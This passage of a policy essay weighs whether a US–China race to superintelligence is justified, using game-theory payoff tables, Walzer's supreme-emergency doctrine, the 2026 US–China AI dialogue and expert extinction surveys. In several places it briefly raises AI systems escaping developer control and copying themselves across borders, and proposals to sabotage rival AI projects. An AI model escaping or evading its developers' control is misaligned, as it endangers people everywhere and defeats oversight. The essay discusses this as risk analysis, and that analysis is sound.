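At the least, the leading state owes other states restraint. While it is ahead, it should not use its AI to disable their defences or shut down their research by force, and it should be willing to accept limits if its rivals accept them too. It then gives up a possible victory but remains as safe as great powers have usually been.

Sharing the benefits asks for more, and cosmopolitans see it as something the leader owes. Amodei's coalition would instead offer benefits "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy", as Spill's *Pope Leo XIV wants to disarm AI* quotes him. A payment for loyalty is not justice, since people in a country that refuses the deal are no less entitled to medicine. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises an argument by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn that those who force a risk on others owe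 them a share of any reward. Superintelligence puts everyone at risk, so everyone should get a share. (Whether compensation can replace consent is another matter.)

According to the same notes, generosity could be nearly free, since 0.00001 percent of a future economy might give every human being an income of $40,000. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost about $330 trillion a year, so the economy would have to be nearly 30 million times as large as today's. If AI made it ten times as large, the same payments would take more than a quarter of everything it produced, a cost that voters in the winning country would notice. The duty to share may turn out to be cheap to meet, but a government's promise to honour it should not depend on that.

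Rights-based cosmopolitans also ask for shared control, because a government that can hand out an income can also withdraw it. Other countries would need real power to block dangerous or aggressive uses of the most advanced systems, for example through inspectors and a joint approval requirement. Ferguson's proposal for American and Chinese cooperation would not be enough, because it would leave out 79 percent of humanity. Handing everything to one world agency that nobody could overrule would not help either, because it might become the despotism Kant feared. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised a related worry about the encyclical in Mint's *'Orwell foretold in 1984'* when he asked how to stop governments with sweeping powers over AI from using it to censor and control their citizens. Dividing control among several bodies that can check one another would reduce both dangers,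 though it would be somewhat slower.

A leading state has offered to give up sole control of a powerful technology before. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Under the Baruch Plan, America would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first. A state that offered to share control of superintelligence would face the same suspicion, especially if it kept racing while it negotiated.

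## Whether a rival's race justifies one's own

Most defences of supremacy assume that if we hold back, our rival will race anyway. They combine this prediction with a moral claim that the rival's expected wrongdoing permits us to do the same. Even if the rival is certain to race, we may have no right to join in, and a state that would be justified in answering a race may be wrong that anyone has started one.

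### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, a country gets 4 points by racing instead of 3, and if the other races, it gets 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both countries therefore race and end up with 2 points each, although each could have had 3 if both had held back.

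The usual excuse for racing is that a country races only because its rival does, and this fits the prisoner's dilemma badly. A country in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it knew that its rival would hold back, because its best outcome is to dominate a country that has done nothing to threaten it. A government that gives this excuse must think it is in a different game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think so too, and they revise the payoffs in three steps. They first cut the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also help only if the developer can stop when a system fails them, which is hard in a race.

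They then cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because finishing first might not bring a decisive advantage. A system at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can also stay close by stealing models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3, while stopping a determined attack by a capable state takes level 5.

At this point they say that racing is no longer dominant, but it has only stopped being strictly dominant. Racing pays the same as restraint if the rival holds back and more if the rival races, so a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. Their case depends on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Restraint then becomes the best reply to restraint. A sceptic can object that this assumes cooperation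 will work, which is the point in dispute. However, the conclusion would hold with a smaller increase, as long as mutual restraint was worth slightly more than racing alone.

### War and loss of control

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar result by accepting what advocates of racing believe. If superintelligence would defeat any army, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with limited strikes on data centres that it hopes will not provoke nuclear retaliation. They see three ways a racing state might avoid this:

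- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing, and there is nobody to beat.
- The state might hide its project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it.
- The rival might expect to win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

They also argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat its owner's too. And the very fast progress that such an advantage would require leaves engineers little time to develop controls. (Their third danger is the concentration of power at home.)

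Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put more weight on the simpler danger that a state may start a race and lose it. They are less sure about the danger of preventive war. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a visible surge in a rival's AI could lead a state to take a similar risk.

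Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each country does best if both hold back, but if one races, the other does better by racing too. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

This conclusion applies only to governments that believe in the dangers. A government that is confident of controlling its AI and doesn't fear an attack may still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and a more cautious rival would then be right to expect it to race. The cautious government can therefore protect itself by persuading its rival that the dangers are real.

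### How likely the rival must be to race

In a trust dilemma, a country's better choice depends on how likely its rival is to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the country, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and restraint while the rival races 0. If the rival's chance of racing is *p*, racing is worth 2 − *p* on average and restraint is worth 3 − 3*p*, so racing is better only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to race.

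The same calculation gives different thresholds for the other payoffs:

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Racing is better if the rival's chance of racing is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | anything |
| Catastrophic risks added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | anything |
| Decisive advantage in doubt | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 0% |
| Benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 67% |
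| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 89% |
| Illustration | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 50% |

The first four rows use payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn against reading much into their numbers beyond how they rank the outcomes. The percentages are therefore not estimates, but they show that two people can agree on how likely China is to race and still disagree about whether the United States should race, because they differ on how bad a race would be.

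All six rows assume that being dominated is worse than a race. If a race could kill everyone, this may be false, and restraint would then be better even against a rival certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what, because they think no real rival is like that. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

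Most governments would not reason like Compton. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, American restraint leaves a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. By building first, the United States raises everyone's risk of extinction from 2 to 10 percent to protect itself from Chinese dominance. Brazilians, who would be under a foreign power either way, might well prefer American restraint.

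### What a rival's wrong permits

"They will do it anyway" can mean that our restraint would change nothing. A factory owner might say this about poisoning a river that a competitor also poisons, and an engineer might say it about a job that someone else would take. The excuse is weak because each is still responsible for the harm they add. The claim that restraint would change nothing is also usually false in a race, because each racer makes the other hurry.

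A better version of the argument is that racing would prevent something worse. Like self-defence, this argument can justify a lot, but only what is needed to prevent the harm.

The phrase can also be a complaint about fairness, that nobody should have to follow a rule alone. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would make himself a prey to others. He concluded that the laws of nature always oblige us to want them followed, but oblige us to follow them ourselves only when we have enough assurance that others will too.

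Some duties between states depend on reciprocity. When states banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, Britain and France reserved the right to stop observing the ban against any enemy that broke it. A state could similarly promise to limit its AI as long as its rivals limited theirs.

Some duties don't lapse when a rival breaks the rules. Since 1929, treaties have forbidden reprisals against prisoners of war, so an army may not abuse its prisoners even if the enemy abuses the prisoners it holds. A state owes this duty to the prisoners themselves, who have not broken any agreement. Similarly, if China races to build advanced AI, that might release the United States from a promise of restraint it had made to China, but not from its duties to Indonesia.

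### Testing and provoking a rival

A state that will restrain itself only if its rival does too has a duty to find out whether the rival would cooperate, as Hobbes's laws of nature imply.

This can be worthwhile even if the answer will probably be no. Suppose, with the payoffs from the illustration, that a government thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to race. If it must decide without learning more, racing is better, with an average payoff of 1.4 against 1.2 for restraint. If it could first learn for certain what the rival would do, there would be a 40 percent chance that both would hold back and get 3, and a 60 percent chance that both would race and get 1, for an average of 1.8. Asking first is therefore better than racing at once, as long as the delay reduces the government's payoff by less than 0.4. No real test would be this reliable, but a government that has never made a serious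 offer can hardly claim that it had no choice.

So far, the calculations have assumed that the rival's decision doesn't depend on ours. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to fear domination. Suppose the rival is 30 percent likely to race if we hold back and 90 percent likely if we race. Holding back is then worth 2.1 and racing only 1.1. But once we have started and the rival has followed, racing is our best reply. The government that started the race can then cite its rival's behaviour as proof that it was right.

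In many legal systems, people who start a fight to get an excuse for hurting someone cannot plead self-defence. A government that provokes a race by mistake is less guilty, and it may still have to protect its citizens from the danger it helped create. But it should do more than its rival to end the race, for example by being the first to make a concession that the other side can check.

A country can easily misjudge how far along its rival is. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach America and that the United States was well ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

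### Matching a rival without ruling it

The two-by-two games leave out the option of keeping up with a rival without trying to rule it, which even a cosmopolitan can accept. Self-defence usually justifies no more than this. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States each needed only enough poison gas to retaliate. All three held large stocks, and none used it against the others in battle.

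A state that keeps pace with a reckless rival has to take many of the same risks. The rival's race therefore justifies only as much speed as the state needs to stay independent, and that justification ends if the rival slows down.

Whether keeping up is enough depends on how a decisive advantage would arise. If it takes a very large lead, a state slightly behind is safe, but if it could come from one sudden leap, a state a month behind might lose its independence for good. This is the best argument for trying to make the leap first. Even so, the state needs to stop its rival from making that leap, and making it first is only one way to do so.

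In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, first by sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would be stable. If better security made sabotage impossible, states would have only missiles left. More efficient algorithms would also eventually let states build advanced AI without large data centres that rivals could target. The proposal is dangerous, but it would let a state defend itself without trying to dominate anyone.

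### Whether restraint is on offer

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public words or conduct that clearly shows an attempt to build it first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Their evidence is useful, but a secret Chinese programme would leave few public signs. The United States has meanwhile moved closer to their description of an arms race by restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models in June and tightening its chip controls in November.

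The diplomatic record is mixed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and raised American export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Yet that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

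The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue between their governments, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. They formally announced it in September, with the Americans calling it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese calling it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the governments promise talks on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and another exchange in November.

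The announced agenda for the US-China talks mostly covers accidents and misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he added that the two countries expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of these topics involves limiting how fast either country develops AI or how powerful that AI may become.

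Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

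Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days earlier, his administration had announced new rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami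 in December.

The two governments share some fears and are willing to talk about them. That makes it somewhat more likely that China would accept limits on development, but neither government publicly offered any in these meetings.

### What would settle the premise

The premise is about what China would do if the United States held back, which nobody can observe unless the United States actually holds back. Heavy Chinese spending on AI is weak evidence for it, because a country that only wanted to avoid falling behind would also spend heavily. A secret state programme to build superintelligence would be stronger evidence, especially if it had begun before any American bid for supremacy.

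The best test of the prediction that China would race even if the United States held back would be a specific offer that bound both countries. The United States might propose that both limit their largest training runs and let inspectors into their data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think inspectors could monitor large computing clusters fairly easily, although better algorithms may eventually make small ones dangerous. If China refused a fair offer of this kind, or accepted it and cheated, the prediction would have strong support. If inspectors found that China complied for several years, the prediction would be wrong.

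A refusal would mean little unless the terms were fair. A freeze at current levels would leave China permanently behind, and the United States would reject the same deal if it were in second place. The test also applies to both governments. A Chinese official who wanted to race could already cite Trump's speech in Shenzhen as evidence that the United States would not hold back if China did.

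## Whether the race is a supreme emergency

Keeping pace with a rival is much easier to justify than trying to rule it. Some advocates of racing reply that this standard applies only in ordinary times. They say that if the loser would never be free again, a government may do things to win that it could not otherwise defend. Governments have often made the same argument in war.

*Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977) gives the best-known account of "supreme emergency". Walzer takes the term from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating, but he believes a real supreme emergency can occur when a danger is both imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind". A terrible threat in the distant future fails this standard, and so does an imminent defeat that would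 cost a country only a province or a large indemnity. If a danger meets both conditions and nothing else will stop it, he thinks a government may break even the rule against deliberately killing civilians.

### Britain between 1940 and 1942

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. For two years after France fell in the summer of 1940, Hitler's armies won nearly everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself. They were so inaccurate that Britain had to bomb whole cities or give up most of its bombing. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the attacking aircraft reached their target, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. In November 1940 Britain told crews to aim at city centres, and by early 1942 it had ruled out aiming at factories and dockyards.

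Walzer describes this decision as wagering a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. The leader can't be sure that the crime is necessary or will work. Walzer says a leader must still take the bet if they have looked hard for alternatives and their fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving.

By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The emergency was over, but most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that. The remaining argument for the bombing was that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall, but Walzer thinks this cannot justify killing civilians.

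He rejects the same argument for Hiroshima. American officials said the atomic bomb had prevented a far bloodier invasion, but the United States itself planned that invasion because it insisted on unconditional surrender. It could have reduced the danger by changing its own aims.

In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics*, Walzer insists that the victims keep their rights throughout, and that a leader who overrides them in a supreme emergency does what he should but is still guilty of a crime. He also says that emergency measures must not cause a disaster, such as the destruction of humanity, that is worse than the one they are meant to prevent, a limit that is very important for AI.

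In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) agrees that Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the war, but for narrower reasons. Walzer is willing, with some hesitation, to let a single nation plead emergency if it alone faces enslavement or extermination. Rawls relies on what a Nazi victory would have meant for constitutional democracy and civilised society. He also thinks a democratic people might sometimes do better to accept defeat if the victor offers moderate terms and a workable political relationship, but Hitler offered only rule by terror. In *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach*, Medina objects that even this exemption treats innocent people merely as means, which conflicts with the respect for persons central to Rawls's theory of justice.

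### Objections to the doctrine

The philosopher Tony Coady objects that Walzer gives states a privilege he denies to others. If a state may kill civilians to save its people, a stateless people facing the same danger could claim the same right, and so could groups we call terrorists. Coady would rather deny the exemption to everyone. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) replies that Walzer confines the exemption tightly and that it follows from the value he places on political communities. This defends Walzer's consistency well, but it doesn't fully answer Coady, because a stateless people can be a political community too.

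In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron (2020) reads Walzer as thinking through what happens when the stakes are too high for ordinary restraint to be viable, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. He considers whether our enemies could plead supreme emergency too. Germany had no comparable plea in 1940, since it was the one trying to conquer Europe. But the question is awkward for anyone who wants to race. If the prospect of a rival's supremacy lets the United States set aside ordinary limits, it lets China do so too, and each government's emergency measures would create an emergency for the other.

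Brian Orend thinks that a leader in a supreme emergency has no permissible option, because killing civilians is wrong and so is failing to protect his own people from slaughter. We may excuse what someone does under such pressure, but that does not justify it, and an excuse is a poor basis for policy. We might forgive a man who panics in a fire and pushes others aside, but not if he had spent years planning to do it. An AI race is also planned over years, through budgets, construction and recruitment.

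Orend adds practical rules for leaders who will act anyway. These leaders should use emergency measures only as a last resort, declare them publicly, ask other countries for help, aim only at survival and have a reasonable chance of success. A secret national project to build superintelligence would break the rule about public declaration, and a project that aimed at supremacy would break the rule about aiming only at survival.

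Daniel Statman points out that discussions of supreme emergency usually assume a malicious enemy and measures that harm people on the enemy's side. Per Sandin imagines a case with no enemy, in which farmers live so closely with their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu is emerging among them. The farmers don't know it, there is no time to explain, and the only way to prevent a pandemic is to isolate them or force dangerous drugs on them. Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine might apply to such a case but doubts that the doctrine is defensible. If the survival of a community is what matters, a small community would be allowed to save itself by causing far more deaths than it has members, as long as those deaths were scattered and no other community disappeared. A race that protected one nation by making AI disasters more likely everywhere could have the same result.

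Sandin's question also allows opponents of racing to plead emergency. If uncontrolled AI is the imminent danger, someone might claim a right to bomb data centres to stop it. That claim would have to pass the same tests as the case for racing.

### Whether the danger is imminent

Soldiers must take precautions to protect civilians even when they do not intend to harm them. A racing government pleads emergency because it wants to skip such precautions, so Walzer's standard is not too strict for the race, even though any deaths it caused would be a side effect. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) goes further and argues that if supreme emergencies exist, a war is justified only in one.

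Advocates of racing tend to place the decisive moment a year or a few years ahead. If the forecast moves forward each year, it cannot be used to tell an emergency from an ordinary year. A better argument for racing is based on when the last chance to act comes. A prisoner whose captor will kill him on Friday need not wait until Friday to fight back if Monday is his last chance. Data centres and power stations take years to build, so a state's last chance to prevent a rival's supremacy could come well before the rival is close to it.

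This is a good reason to relax the test of imminence, but the government must then explain why it will have no later chance to act. Churchill's Norwegian plan shows the danger of acting too early. Britain mined Norway's waters in April 1940, before its army had fought a battle. Germany, which had learned of British planning, invaded the next day and received its ore for the rest of the war. Walzer says Britain overrode Norway's rights "at the first minute rather than the last".

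### Whether a rival's victory would be like a Nazi victory

In Walzer's account, defeats range from a small loss of territory to the surrender of independence and the murder of millions. If China merely led in AI, the United States would suffer a loss near the mild end of that range. Only a decisive Chinese advantage could bring a loss close to the severe end, and even then much would depend on what China did with it.

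China's government severely represses dissidents and minorities, which is reason enough to fear living at its mercy. But Nazi Germany was already conquering, enslaving and murdering other peoples, whereas the fear of China is mostly about what it might do with power it doesn't have. In a preface he added in 2006, Walzer argues that governments should go to war over the evil that others are doing, not the evil they are capable of. He thought containment was a better response than war to Saddam Hussein, who had already committed aggression and massacre. Rawls would ask whether a political relationship with the rival was possible. The United States and China trade and negotiate, and they have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so such a relationship is clearly possible at present.

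A defender of racing can reply that a decisive advantage would outlast the government that won it. Today's leaders in Beijing might be moderate and their successors cruel, and nobody could remove either. That makes permanent subjection far worse than most defeats, but it might still not meet a stricter standard. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, distinguishes those who think civilian immunity is absolute from those who would override it only in extreme cases. His own exception is for "moral disaster", which includes the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land, but not the loss of self-government alone.

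### Whether racing would prevent it

Walzer asks us to suppose that without the bombing, Germany would have been far less likely to be defeated. The corresponding question about AI is how much racing lowers a rival's chance of gaining supremacy, after accounting for how the rival reacts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state that keeps pace and tests its systems properly faces a 15 percent chance of permanent subjection. Racing lowers this only to 12 percent because the rival speeds up too; if the rival carried on as before, the chance would fall to 5 percent. Suppose also that the extra haste on both sides adds 2 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. Since racing lowers the chance of subjection by 3 points and raises the chance of extinction by 2, it is worthwhile only if subjection is more than two-thirds as bad as the death of everyone on Earth.

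Walzer's bomber commanders committed a terrible but limited crime, whose harm they could roughly foresee, to prevent an evil with no clear limit. In an AI race, the emergency measure itself could also do harm with no clear limit. If there is a serious chance that racing will destroy humanity, it conflicts with the one constraint that Walzer keeps even in a supreme emergency. Walzer wrote of the Iraq war that leaders are not morally allowed to be optimistic about the harm it will do when they impose the risks on other people. The same should apply to advocates of racing who dismiss the danger because they are confident that engineers can control superintelligence.

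Alternatives also matter. Walzer and Rawls both think the United States had a duty to try to negotiate with Japan before using the atomic bomb, even though nobody knew whether Japan would accept reasonable terms. A government that could still match its rival without racing, or make a serious offer of joint limits, has not reached its last resort.

The race also endangers people in neutral countries. Walzer thinks a supreme emergency can override a neutral country's rights, so this danger does not automatically defeat the emergency plea. But he allows overriding them only when it is necessary to avert the disaster, not when it merely makes victory quicker or the struggle less risky. Indonesians, whose government threatens nobody, have done even less to deserve the risks of an AI race than German civilians had done to deserve British bombs.

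### The Pentagon's emergency without a declaration

In a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders on January 9, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth commits the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and tells officials to approach trade-offs "as if we were at war". He also sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

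The memorandum is about adopting AI, not building AGI. Some of its plans are fairly ordinary, such as giving three million staff access to American models. Others are more dangerous, such as using AI agents to support everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment". He may mean AI that fails to do what its users intend, or offices that have not yet agreed on a common approach. The first would be much more alarming, but either way he puts speed ahead of caution.

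In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) object that the Pentagon will measure success by how quickly it adopts AI rather than how well the AI works, and they criticise the lack of detailed guidance on the laws of armed conflict. They compare the plan with the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War, whose sensors the Viet Cong defeated with fairly simple countermeasures. Hegseth could answer that frequent field tests would expose such failures sooner. That is plausible for software that handles paperwork, but field testing is a bad way to discover that an AI system picks the wrong targets.

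Hegseth reasons as if the United States faced a supreme emergency, though he never claims that it does. He treats delay as so dangerous that ordinary safeguards must give way, but he does not say what disaster more careful testing would cause or how close it is. Even a real war would not by itself be a supreme emergency for Walzer, who points out that every war is an emergency and that the rules of war exist for such times. Hegseth also expects the race to continue "for the foreseeable future", so he gives no point at which the safeguards would return.

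### Nuclear deterrence as a permanent emergency

Walzer does accept one emergency with no end in sight, the threat of nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to kill millions of civilians, and he thinks it is immoral to threaten mass murder, even for a government that hopes never to carry it out. But a state that cannot retaliate is at the mercy of any nuclear power willing to threaten it. He concludes that supreme emergency "has become a permanent condition" and that the deterrent threat is defensible only because nuclear war would be so much worse.

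Nuclear deterrence is a more helpful precedent for advocates of racing than the bombing of Germany. Walzer's case for the bombing depended on the special evil of Nazism, but he says the case for deterrence doesn't depend on any particular view of the Soviet regime. It is enough that, without deterrence, a new technology would leave a nation helpless before a great power, as superintelligence might.

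Even so, deterrence and a race for supremacy affect other people differently. Walzer thinks we can live with deterrence because it doesn't injure or confine the civilians it threatens. He may make it sound safer than it is, since it exposes them to the risk of accidental war. But a deterrent can sit unused for decades, while a race keeps producing more powerful systems with less time to test each one.

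Both sides can have a deterrent, but if one gained supremacy, the other would be in the helpless position that Walzer calls intolerable. His argument therefore supports building whatever AI a state needs to preserve its ability to retaliate, but it applies equally to the rival. He also believes that a state relying on deterrence must look for an alternative and take some risks to find one.

### The best case for an emergency

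An advocate of racing could still describe a situation that passes Walzer's tests. Suppose American intelligence learned that China had secretly automated most of its AI research and was months from being able to disable the American nuclear arsenal. Suppose also that China had refused inspections, attempts at sabotage had failed, and American companies could catch up in time only by dropping most of their safety tests. The danger would be imminent, the loss of independence might be permanent, and the gentler options would have failed.

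In that situation, Walzer's doctrine would probably permit the United States to hurry, provided the added risk of destroying humanity was very small. Rawls might also want to know what terms China would offer. To show that it was really in this situation, the government would need evidence of several kinds:

- Direct evidence of what the Chinese project was for and how far it had got, checked by people outside the executive branch. Heavy spending and ambitious speeches would not be enough.
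- Technical evidence that the expected Chinese lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, and that an American sprint could prevent this.
- Test results showing that Americans could keep control of the systems they built in a hurry.
- A record of serious offers to China and of its refusals.

Much of this evidence would be secret, so the people bearing the risk could not judge it. Allied governments and members of Congress from both parties could examine some of it, which would at least make it harder for a president to invent an emergency.

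No public evidence in late 2026 comes close to showing that the race is a supreme emergency. Even Amodei, who fears a Chinese lead, thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions.

If such an emergency arose, it would permit haste only until the danger had passed. Governments find it hard to stop at that point. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after its scientists learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. An American government that had rushed to stop China would have to bring back its safety tests and admit that it had wronged the people it endangered. Since American survival did not require supremacy, the government would also have to leave China able to defend itself.

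## Whether a race's risks may be imposed on countries that take no part

About 79 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and very few of their countries have a company that builds frontier AI. Ghana, for example, has about 35 million people and no such company. It cannot win the race or stop it, but Ghanaians may also die if the race ends in disaster. Even if a government is allowed to favour its own citizens, it has to explain what gives it the right to endanger Ghanaians.

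Some countries outside the race contribute to it. The Netherlands sells the machines that make advanced chips, and Malaysia hosts data centres that use those chips. Such countries profit from the race and could do something to slow it, so they have a weaker complaint about its risks than Ghana does.

### Dangers that cross borders

An AI system that escaped its developers' control could copy itself to computers in any country. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, which they think would probably kill everyone. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to frontier AI, and their view is among the most pessimistic in the field.

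A war between the racing states would also reach Ghana. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race speeds up military automation, perhaps including the automation of nuclear launch decisions, which might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. An OpenAI paper on international security compares the present to the first years of the Cold War, which the world survived with "a great degree of luck". In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could ruin enough harvests to starve more than 5 billion people, most of them far from the fighting. China has fewer warheads than Russia, so a war with China would probably produce less soot, but countries that import much of their food would still have reason to fear it.

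Criminals or terrorists could use stolen or openly released AI to make a new pathogen, and the resulting pandemic would probably be worst where hospitals are weakest. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of misuse as high if companies continue with little regulation, and as low if the United States runs a single national project, because fewer people could get hold of the models. But they rate the dangers of lost control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under a national project.

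Economic dependence on foreign AI can harm a country even without an accident. This harm is far milder than extinction but much more likely. If Ghana's banks and hospitals come to run on AI rented from American or Chinese firms, a foreign government could cut off their access. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly this can happen when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most advanced models.

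### What experts expect

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of a survey of AI researchers about the future of their field. The group published the latest round in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

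Survey respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents put the likelihood at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

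These figures include permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, and they cover all future AI rather than the extra danger from racing. Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The respondents were also guessing about something that has never happened, and expertise in building AI may not make someone good at such forecasts.

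The researchers also disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) examined the 1,321 of them who answered the same question about extinction or disempowerment. Their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, even without the highest and lowest 5 percent. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and most gave answers of about 10 percent. Those answers probably reflect published surveys, so they are not independent evidence.

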